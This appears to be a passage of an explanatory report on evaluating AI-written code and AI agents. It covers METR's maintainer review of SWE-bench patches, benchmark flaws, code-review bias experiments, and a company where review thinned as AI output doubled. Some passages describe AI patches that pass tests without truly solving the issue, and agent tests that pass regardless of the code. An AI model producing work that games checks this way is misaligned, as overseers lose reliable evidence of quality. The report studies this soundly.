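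Memory also has limits when the agent has the data but misinterprets them. Palcuie found that a written note about the lost cache helped Claude with that situation, but Claude still confused correlation with causation in others.

Better access could partly replace an engineer's sense of what is missing. A company could give the agent a complete list of its systems and require each report to name those the agent hadn't examined. In the case of the deleted image, the report would have listed AWS. With hundreds of systems, though, a list of unexamined systems would be too long to use, and someone would have to judge which gaps mattered. An agent might also learn to make that judgement, but neither field study tested whether it could.

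An on-call engineer needs both facts and priorities to weigh a fix against its side effects. Rolling back a faulty release can remove security patches that engineers have merged since the last good version, and Google expects this to happen more often as AI increases the number of changes. Software can list those patches and predict how much capacity a repair will use, but it can't determine from telemetry whether the company would prefer another hour of downtime to an hour without a patch. Managers can write down some of these priorities in advance, but the engineer will still face situations the managers didn't foresee.

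Palcuie shares Bainbridge's concern about lost practice. He worries that if agents handle the easy incidents, new engineers will be unprepared for a serious one that the model can't resolve. D'Antonio and Xie are more optimistic. They report that newcomers learned procedures faster by watching the agent's suggestions, although they didn't measure this. Google considers it counterproductive to preserve manual skills artificially and wants its engineers to design safeguards for agents instead. But its system still hands an incident to a person when the agent can't find the cause, and Google relies on experts to verify the examples it uses to evaluate its agents.

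## AI-written code that passed its tests but not its maintainers

AI-written code seems easier to evaluate than an agent's diagnosis of an incident, because a program can run the code and check the result. Many coding benchmarks work this way, and AI companies use the scores to advertise their models. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. The study estimates that the maintainers of real projects would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches (code changes) that pass SWE-bench, one of these benchmarks.

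### How METR set up the comparison

The benchmark METR used, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a written report of a bug or missing feature. The model gets the issue and the code as it was before the issue was fixed, and writes a patch. An automated grader then runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, while the rest already pass and should still pass after the patch.

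METR recruited two maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. The four reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's issues. METR mixed in 47 human-written patches for these issues that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones.

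Maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable. The main results use only reviews of AI patches that had passed the tests. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as refused.

### Correcting for noisy judgement

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although somebody had once merged every one of them. A model therefore couldn't be expected to reach 100% even if its patches were as good as the human ones. METR corrects for this with a division:

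Adjusted score = (share of AI patches accepted) / (share of human patches accepted)

Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, so if they accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 0.34/0.68, or 50% of the human baseline. The automated grader's scores need no adjustment because all the human patches passed the tests.

On average, the grader's scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted maintainer scores. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply roughly these averages:

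| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 58% | 23% | 33% |
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 100% |

Maintainers accepted about four in ten of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with almost seven in ten of the human patches that had passed them.

The adjusted gap is less certain than its decimal place implies, because the baseline comes from only 47 human patches. The true baseline could plausibly be from about 55% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

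The correction also accounts only for good patches that reviewers wrongly reject. Suppose a model writes 50 good patches and 50 bad ones, and reviewers accept 34 of the good ones (68%) and 5 of the bad ones. The overall acceptance rate is 39%, so the adjusted score is 0.39/0.68, or 57%, although only half the patches were good.

### Three reasons for refusal

METR sorted the refusals mainly into three groups: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem. The example of poor code quality is a real AI patch from a different benchmark. The examples of the other two are hypothetical patches for real issues in Django, a framework for building websites.

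*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task from jsonschema, a C++ project. The maintainer wanted every warning to go through one new function, which would add a prefix and print the message to standard error. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will end up there.

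A patch can resolve an issue and still break other code. In one Django issue, the login code queried the database even when no username was given. When the username is missing, the existing code looks for another identifier, such as an email address, and the real fix stops only after that step. The obvious patch, which stops as soon as the username is missing, would resolve the issue as written but lock out people on sites that pass an email address instead.

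**Not solving the problem.** Another issue reported that two Django validators, one for ASCII usernames and one for Unicode, accepted names ending in a line break. A patch that corrected only the ASCII validator would look complete to anyone who tried to reproduce the error with an ASCII name, and it would pass the tests if they covered only that validator.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't solve the problem. With Claude 4 Opus, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved that quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

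### What more tests could catch

Two more tests could catch the Django faults, one logging in with an email address and the other trying a Unicode name with a line break. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul similarly read some of the refusals as a sign that the projects had too few tests, in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). But someone has to think of the missing case first, and a maintainer who remembers that some sites log people in by email is more likely to do so.

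A test of the program's output can't catch the jsonschema fault, because both versions print the same text. The maintainer objects to the extra work the code will cause later, which depends on how the project is likely to change. Ritter considers such judgements partly a matter of opinion. That is reasonable, since another maintainer who never expected to redirect the warnings might accept the patch.

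Once a maintainer has put an objection into words, though, software can often apply it. FrontierCode, a benchmark built by Lu and colleagues at Cognition, which sells coding agents, checks patches against criteria written by more than 20 maintainers. Some criteria limit which files a patch may touch or how many lines it may change. For style, a language model compares the patch with a written description of what the maintainer wants. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail. This exposes tests that pass regardless of what the code does, but not tests based on the agent's misunderstanding of the task.

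The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, including building the task and its criteria. A project can't spend that long on every pull request, but it can turn recurring objections into permanent rules. Reviewers would then have more time for objections nobody has written down yet.

### Flaws in the benchmark's tests

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. The engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of the problems (59.4%).

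In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests for pylint, a code checker, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the issue, so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that wasn't in the description. One problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, described a single bug, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three.

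Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. The 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the full set, and OpenAI audited only the problems that were difficult for its model.

These flaws could affect METR's results, since METR assumed that maintainers would refuse any patch that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found one issue where the grader had rejected valid work. The sample was small and not random. But overly strict tests can't explain the main finding, which concerns patches that passed.

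OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the Django login fix almost exactly from a fragment of the issue. A high score can therefore partly reflect memory. The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the broken tasks have the opposite fault, with tests so thin that incomplete fixes pass.

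### What the study leaves open

METR's study shows a weakness in the models' patches, but not that a person would have done better under the same conditions. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments. The human patches were the versions that projects had merged, which most developers reach only after feedback. A fair comparison would need human first drafts, or AI patches revised after review. METR thinks better instructions to the models could probably fix many of the quality problems.

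The maintainers also had to judge the patches without their projects' automated checks, which could not run on code that old. METR did tell them that the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They may have recognised some human patches from their own projects, or guessed from the style that other patches came from a model. On the other hand, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which removed one common reason for rejecting the models' patches.

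The human patches changed about 17 lines on average. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier, smaller study, used much harder tasks whose human solutions averaged over 500 lines, and it also counted missing tests and documentation as failures. Most changes to a live service probably fall between these two sizes, so an operations team could not apply either study's rate to its own pull requests.

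### Newer models and real projects

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the scores now describe an earlier generation. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, argued in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* that if AI capabilities double every three to six months, even a two- to tenfold shortfall soon closes. It is unclear from METR's data whether the gap between maintainer and test scores is closing. The maintainer scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference became small and uncertain when METR included only models that had led the field at their release.

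FrontierCode has results for newer models. At its release in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. A patch scores zero if it breaks any rule the maintainer considers essential and otherwise earns partial credit for quality, so the percentages are not the share of patches a maintainer would merge. The benchmark also uses deliberately difficult tasks and includes no score for human developers, so the results can't show whether the gap METR measured has shrunk. Cognition has since revised the benchmark, and version 2.0 is now out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

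Acceptance rates in real projects are a limited guide to code quality because they vary for reasons unrelated to the code. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found that projects accepted 85.8% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 55.0% of those from GitHub Copilot. But the agents worked on different tasks in different projects, and *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that documentation changes had higher acceptance rates.

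The project's habits also make a large difference to whether agents' code is accepted. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at agents' fixes for performance problems. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Among Copilot fixes that nobody had commented on, the accepted and refused ones were similar in size and description length but came from projects with different records of accepting agents' work.

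Rejection is often a poor measure of code quality. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 353 rejected agent pull requests in popular projects. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failed test or a comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as someone having already submitted the same change, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

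*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two studies that compare agents' pull requests with human ones. In one, popular projects accepted the agents' pull requests less often. In the other, projects merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than those the same developers had written themselves. The second study controls for differences between developers and projects, but developers may give an agent different work from the work they do themselves.

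The most recent study, *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), shows that a merge can be weak evidence of independent review. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests by Claude Code users, the users merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Half of all merges took less than half an hour.

Hua also followed 297 developers who lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, when a US export control directive suspended it. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, and the true difference could be zero. The share also didn't rise after five upgrades to higher-scoring models. One explanation is that the older models could already do the work people gave them. Another is that almost everything gets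 merged when authors approve their own pull requests, so a better model has little room to raise the rate. Hua acknowledges that the study would underestimate any improvement that shows up mainly when someone else reviews the code.

None of these studies repeats METR's test with current models by having maintainers judge patches without knowing whether another person or a machine wrote them. Until someone does, neither a high merge rate nor METR's old gap is evidence of whether new models meet maintainers' standards.

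### How far experienced reviewers agree

The 68% figure also suggests some inconsistency among maintainers, since experienced reviewers sent back almost a third of the code that their own projects had already merged. Some of the difference may have other causes, as standards may have risen since the original merge and the reviewers lacked their usual tools.

The maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so they considered roughly half of the refused human patches nearly done. In a normal review, the contributor would make the last changes and the project would merge the patch a little later.

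METR repeated the analysis, this time passing every patch that a maintainer had rated more than 80% complete. The models still scored only about half of what the automated grader gave them, so disagreement over finishing touches doesn't explain the gap.

METR can't say how often two maintainers would agree on the same patch, because it divided the scikit-learn patches between two reviewers and had only one reviewer for each of the other projects. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. The pytest figure could reflect the project's standards, the kind of issues it has or a strict reviewer.

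OpenAI's audits are further evidence that experts miss flaws or disagree. Three experts had independently reviewed every problem before it entered SWE-bench Verified, yet later reviewers found the flaws described above. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers form a view of each suspect task before they saw an AI system's analysis, and it escalated their disagreements for further review. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while researchers working with AI agents settled on 200. The engineers were also more than twice as likely as the researchers to say that a task's main fault was tests that covered too little.

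One reviewer's verdict is therefore a noisy measurement. Requiring a second approval stops more bad patches but also sends back more good ones. Suppose each reviewer accepts a sound patch 68% of the time, independently of the others. Two reviewers will disagree about it 44% of the time, and both will accept it only 46% of the time (0.68 × 0.68). If a majority of three decides instead, the patch gets through 76% of the time. Real reviewers are not fully independent, since they share a project's habits and sometimes its blind spots, so the actual gain would be smaller.

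A company that wants to compare an agent's code with its engineers' code can use METR's method and have reviewers judge both kinds of patches without labels. If the reviewers also reject a third of the human patches, the company will know that not every rejection is the agent's fault. The comparison won't show how many defects the reviewers missed, because measuring that requires patches with known errors.

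## Experiments on automation bias in code review

Three experiments, with 861 participants in total, used code with known errors so that researchers could count the defects reviewers missed. Only the smallest, with 29 developers, compared reviewers who had an automated aid with reviewers who had none, which a test of automation bias requires. The two larger ones examined how reviewers' judgement is affected by the complexity of the code and by what they are told about its author.

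### Wrong suggestions in complex code

On platforms such as GitHub, someone can answer a reviewer's comment with a ready-made edit, which others accept or reject with one click. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested how well developers judge such edits. Each of the 385 participants reviewed a change that included a proposed edit. The code was simple or complex, the edit was correct or wrong, and a label attributed the edit to a person or to AI.

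Participants accepted wrong edits more often when the code was complex. Accepting a wrong edit is an error of commission if the edit comes from an AI tool. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05), meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in 20. The p-value doesn't measure how many more wrong edits a team should expect to accept.

Suppose a reviewer notices that a loop leaves out the last order in a list. The proposed edit makes the loop run two steps further instead of one, so the program tries to read an order that doesn't exist. In a five-line function, she can count the steps. If the loop sits inside two others and skips cancelled orders, she has to keep track of several numbers at once, while accepting the edit takes one click. Singh and colleagues expected complexity to make people more likely to accept edits without fully checking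 them. Their result fits that explanation, but reviewers could also try just as hard on complex code and still miss more errors.

The "human" and "AI" labels made no detectable difference, so people may accept wrong suggestions in general, without any special trust in machines. The label could still have a modest effect. If half the participants saw each label and each participant made one decision, an experiment of this size would reliably detect a gap of about 14 percentage points in acceptance but would probably miss a gap of five. Every participant had an edit to judge, so the experiment didn't test whether people would have reviewed the code better without one.

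### What reviewers miss after reading an automated review

Measuring errors of omission requires a list of everything the aid should have found. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, made such a list by planting 48 problems in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. The problems included duplicated code, misleading documentation and faulty logic. The 29 participants were all current or former professional developers, with an average of 11.4 years of programming experience.

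The researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. One group of reviewers worked alone. A second group started from a review written by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments. A third group started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote this review themselves but told participants it was automatic, to imitate a future tool that misses nothing.

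| | No automated review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| All problems reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers who started from GPT-4's reviews finished with no more of the planted problems than reviewers working alone, who found about half, even though GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of them on average. Roughly, for every 100 planted problems, GPT-4 flags 42 and misses 58. If the assisted reviewers keep all 42 and end with 50, they have found only 8 of the 58 themselves, or 14%. At the rate of reviewers working alone, they would have found 29 of the 58, for a total of 71.

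These figures are approximate because they mix a mean with a median. The problems GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find. Still, errors of omission like the one in the price-service example would produce this pattern. The aid in Skitka's flight simulation improved overall performance, but here GPT-4 seems to have replaced some of the reviewers' own searching without increasing the total number of problems found.

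The locations of the comments support this explanation. Each reviewer covered about as many lines with GPT-4's help as without it, but those who had its help tended to comment on the same lines as one another. For the Java program that converts numbers, three people working without GPT-4 raised eight problems in places that neither of the others had mentioned, while three people who started from GPT-4's review raised only three such problems. A second reviewer is valuable mainly for noticing different things, so a team loses some of that value if both reviewers read the same automated comments first. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend showing the automated review only after the manual one.

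Existing comments can also help reviewers. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment with 85 participants in which Spadini and colleagues found that existing comments led reviewers to particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. They also cite Fregnan and colleagues, who found that reviewers are more likely to catch a bug in a file they inspect early. Reviewers therefore spread their attention unevenly even without AI.

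Most of what GPT-4 added was minor. Two developers outside the experiment rated the severity of the problems from 1 (optional to fix) to 3 (enough to block the change). The planted problems averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for other problems that people found by themselves and 1.6 for other problems that GPT-4 raised. One of GPT-4's comments was that some fairly clear code "might benefit from comments". In another program, it missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16. The two raters often differed by a point, so the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 means little, but the planted problems were clearly more serious than the rest.

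Participants kept an average of 89% of the problems GPT-4 had raised. The raters judged how serious the comments were but not whether they were true, so this figure is not a rate of errors of commission.

The automated reviews saved no time. Reviewers had to read even the complete review and check it against the code, and the median session with it was 13 minutes longer than the median session without help. Times varied so much between people that this difference could be due to chance. Confidence hardly changed either. Reviewers who missed half the planted problems with GPT-4's help were about as sure of their work as those who missed half without it.

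For every ten extra years of programming experience, participants' confidence was on average about a quarter of a point higher on the five-point scale, but they did not find more of the planted problems. This is weak evidence against the value of experience, because the researchers deliberately chose programs that any experienced developer could understand, so nobody could benefit from remembering, for example, that a standby server no longer exists or that a policy deletes old images.

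GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current tools probably catch more than 42% of such problems, which would leave fewer omissions for a reviewer to catch. Reviewers could also have less reason to look for them, but the experiment doesn't test this because the complete review left no problems unflagged for them to miss.

### AI labels and senior names

Reviewers also see who wrote a change and, increasingly, whether AI helped. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) showed four short pieces of code to 447 software engineers at Microsoft, who produced 1,788 reviews. One piece contained four planted bugs, two contained two each and one contained none. Each piece named a fictional author, either a Level 1 engineer (the lowest grade in the study) or a Principal Engineer, and stated whether AI had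 helped generate the code. The researchers shuffled these details between participants, so each piece appeared with every combination of author grade and AI disclosure.

Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the author's competence. The estimated effect was a drop of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings spread), with a plausible range from a drop of 0.130 to a rise of 0.061. Gai and colleagues had earlier found a drop equivalent to about 0.28 standard deviations at a large Chinese technology company, which is well outside that range.

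The two results can be reconciled, because the penalty in the Chinese company came almost entirely from engineers who had not adopted AI themselves, while 97.8% of the Microsoft participants used it to generate code. In an older experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students accepted code less often when a machine was named as its sole author, whereas the Microsoft label named a person who had used AI as a tool. A company where few engineers use AI, or where agents submit changes under their own names, could still see a penalty.

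Some participants may have overlooked the sentence about AI. At least a few noticed it, since 28 of 238 optional written remarks on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the other code.

Reviewers rated identical code 0.15 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of quality, readability and security when it carried a Principal Engineer's name, and they rated its author 0.18 higher on competence. These effects are small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a reviewer of the Principal's copy would give a higher score than a reviewer of the other copy about 54 times in 100, compared with 50 if the name made no difference. A one-grade difference in rank would probably matter less. The effect did not differ detectably between senior and junior reviewers, so there is no sign that experience protected against it.

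When asked for the code author's job level, participants gave the level shown on screen in only 48.1% of reviews. Butler and colleagues suspect that many gave the level the code seemed to deserve, as a tester had done in a pilot. Others may not have read the title, in which case the average effect understates the title's influence on those who read it.

A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean the review was less careful. The number of comments didn't depend on the author's rank, and the published results don't compare how many planted bugs participants caught under each name. Some reviewers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began requiring at least one partway through the study. Butler and colleagues don't say how often this happened, so it can't be used as a miss rate. Reviewers who left no comments may have missed the bugs, or may have seen them and not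 bothered to write them down in an experiment. Requiring a comment does little to show which, since a remark about a variable name would be enough.

An author's rank can also be informative. In more than two million code reviews at Google, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of receiving strong pushback than junior ones. Butler and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that reviewers' bias toward the author's name could account for a third of that difference. Better code and different kinds of work may explain much of the rest.

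Nobody has measured how many defects reviewers miss in AI-assisted changes from senior engineers, so any conclusion about them is an inference. In the Microsoft experiment, the advantage of a senior name was not detectably smaller when the author had disclosed AI use. A senior engineer's reputation rests largely on code she wrote or examined closely, so it is weaker evidence about code that an agent wrote and she skimmed. Reviewers may still give that code the same credit. The sign-off rule that the Financial Times attributed to Amazon would have added scrutiny only for junior and mid-level engineers, not for senior engineers, whom reviewers already rate most generously.

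### Faults that look plausible

Some engineers argue that AI-written code is harder to check however it is labelled. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that programmers who write a non-trivial change to an unfamiliar system themselves have to understand the system, or the change won't work. By contrast, a reviewer can approve an AI-generated change that has already passed its tests while mistakenly believing that she understands it.

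A reviewer must judge her own understanding, which people often do badly. Spinellis cites the "illusion of explanatory depth", a finding that people think they know how things such as sewing machines and can openers work until someone asks them to explain. He adds that human programmers make many kinds of mistakes, such as losing track of a detail or misapplying a rule, and that a reviewer who thinks differently can often spot them. A language model builds its output from likely continuations, so even its faulty code tends to look right.

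Part of this argument applies to all code review. A maintainer who reads a colleague's pull request didn't write that code either and can be just as wrong in thinking they understand it. But the colleague probably had to understand the change to write it and can answer questions about it, whereas it's possible that nobody has understood an agent's change.

These experiments have not tested Spinellis's claim about plausible faults, because none compares mistakes made by AI with mistakes made by people. Tufano and colleagues planted their problems by hand. Butler and colleagues kept the code the same and changed the description of its author. Neither their study nor that of Singh and colleagues found a label effect, but this doesn't count against Spinellis, because his argument concerns the faults themselves and would hold even if reviewers didn't know where the code came from.

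In the experiments, people accepted more wrong edits in complex code, as one would expect if they approve changes they only partly understand. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) suggests that presentation matters too. Programmers first tried a coding problem alone, then received an AI-generated solution with or without explanatory comments. The comments affected how closely their final code resembled the AI's, whatever their level of expertise. But the programmers were writing code, not reviewing it, and comments can help a reader understand a solution as well as make it look trustworthy.

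Spinellis expects junior programmers to be more likely to accept faulty AI code, since people with less skill tend to overestimate themselves. That is plausible for complicated systems, but in the study by Tufano and colleagues, participants with more years of experience found no more problems than the others and felt more confident in their reviews.

To test the main claim, researchers could collect real faults from AI-written and human-written changes, match them for severity and size, remove the labels and count how many of each kind reviewers find.

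### Stated distrust and actual checking

Many reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and asked them the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Almost two thirds (64.9%) said they initially trusted AI-written ones less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. The share who said they would block a change while still unsure about it was 19.4% for human-written code and 43.9% for AI-written code.

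The AI label had no detectable effect in the experiments, although these answers suggest it should have made participants harsher. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because they asked different people about different decisions. A survey respondent probably imagines a large change from an agent, while a participant at Microsoft saw a short piece of code by a named colleague. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey on the same subject, warns that such answers show perceptions and stated judgements, not what reviewers do. People can also misreport how they review. In an eye-tracking study that Butler and colleagues cite, every participant looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2% reported doing so.

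The same caution applies to people who say they check AI output. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 119 practitioners. Many said they turned to an AI tool before the documentation or a colleague, but still verified its output. The survey did not record how thorough that verification was or what it caught.

Some evidence suggests that people check code differently when they know AI wrote it. In a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues, described by Rahman and colleagues, 28 students repaired code that a language model had written. Those who knew its origin put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures. In records from real projects, human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic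 Code Review* (2026). The extra rounds may reflect closer scrutiny, or the AI-generated code may have more faults to fix.

People seem less ready to follow AI advice in that study, where projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. Participants in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 raised, but they only had to leave a comment in place, whereas adopting a suggestion means changing the code. A low adoption rate also doesn't prevent errors of omission, because someone can reject most of an AI reviewer's comments and still look only at the code it commented on.

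Developers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced open-source developers did in their own projects. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. An experiment by Perry and colleagues, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, found a similar error about code quality. Its 47 participants wrote less secure code with an AI assistant but were more confident that it was secure.

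METR measured the slowdown with tools from early 2025, so it should not be read as a current figure. A follow-up published in February 2026 pointed toward a speed-up, but METR considered the result unreliable because some developers declined to take part, or held back tasks, when they might have to work without AI. The same reluctance could make Tufano and colleagues' comparison harder to repeat with current tools.

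## Review capacity at a company that doubled its output

Participants in the code review experiments each judged only a few pieces of code. At work, reviewers face a queue, and AI tools can lengthen it faster than a company can add reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 28 months at one software company where this happened. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output had roughly doubled by the tenth month, but a smaller share of the code received human review.

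The company, which the researchers don't name, sells customer-support software to other businesses. Its developers used two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, with no limit on spending, so the researchers treat the gain in output as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

### Measuring the gain in output

The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, then subtracts the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early adopters already opened far more pull requests before they had the tools.

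Suppose a developer opens 20 pull requests a month before she starts using AI and 26 afterwards, a rise of 30%. Over the same months, colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 22, a rise of 10%, probably because of something other than AI, such as a busy season or pressure from the new target. Dividing 1.30 by 1.10 gives an estimated gain of about 18% from her use of AI. Developers started using AI at different times, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of company-wide events.

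Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By the researchers' preferred estimate, a developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept growing as she used it more, reaching 1.46 times its earlier level at April 2026 usage. The rest of the increase was a company-wide trend that the researchers could not attribute to the tools with their method.

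The doubling is a direct count of output, but AI's share of it is less certain because developers chose when to start using AI. If someone joins a busy new project and starts using AI in the same month, the estimate includes the extra work in AI's effect. Estimates of the average gain range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The two methods that avoid using earlier adopters as a comparison group give results at the low end, and neither result is statistically significant at the usual threshold.

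People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The study can't measure how useful the added code was. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the true effect could be zero.

### Twice the load for each reviewer

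The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, partly because the company had more developers. The number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The shares that received each kind of review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | At the end of the study |
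|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. Reviewers still approved half of all pull requests without comment, but as human review covered a smaller share of pull requests, these approvals rose from about 56% of human reviews to about 70%. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month while giving roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

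For every 100 pull requests the company had before, it had about 310 at the end. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The doubled load per reviewer includes pull requests that no person reviewed. Excluding those, each reviewer looked at roughly 1.6 times as many as before.

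The presence or absence of a comment doesn't prove whether a review was careful. A reviewer may read a change closely, find nothing wrong and approve it without writing anything. The company's records show when she approved the change but not how long she spent reading it, so they can't be used to distinguish a careful approval from an automatic one.

Reviewers did not treat AI-authored code more lightly. For the same author in the same month, AI-authored pull requests were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments, after allowing for size. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. Merging slowed across the company for a while. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and the figure then fell. The company recovered its speed by merging more changes without written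 human comments, including through automatic approval. Among pull requests that did get a written human comment, the slowest tenth still took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the rise in volume.

Other projects have moved in the opposite direction. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. But 40.1% of the agents' pull requests had been examined only by the developer who set the agent to work, while 21.5% of human-written ones had been examined only by their author. Agents' code therefore gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if they don't.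 Together, the two studies don't support a general claim that AI leads to less human review.

### The case for less human review

The company's results are a serious argument for relying less on people. The number of changes tripled, and a further fifth of them skipped human review. If human reviewers had been stopping many serious defects, developers should then have had to undo more of their changes or repair more of them soon after merging, but He and colleagues found no increase in either.

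A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests at the end than at the start, and a developer's own share also didn't rise after she started using AI.

The researchers also checked whether developers soon had to fix their AI-authored code. In the week after an AI-authored pull request was merged, the developer who opened it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. Developers were generally busier after AI-authored changes, and the researchers found no sign that they spent a disproportionate share of their time on repairs.

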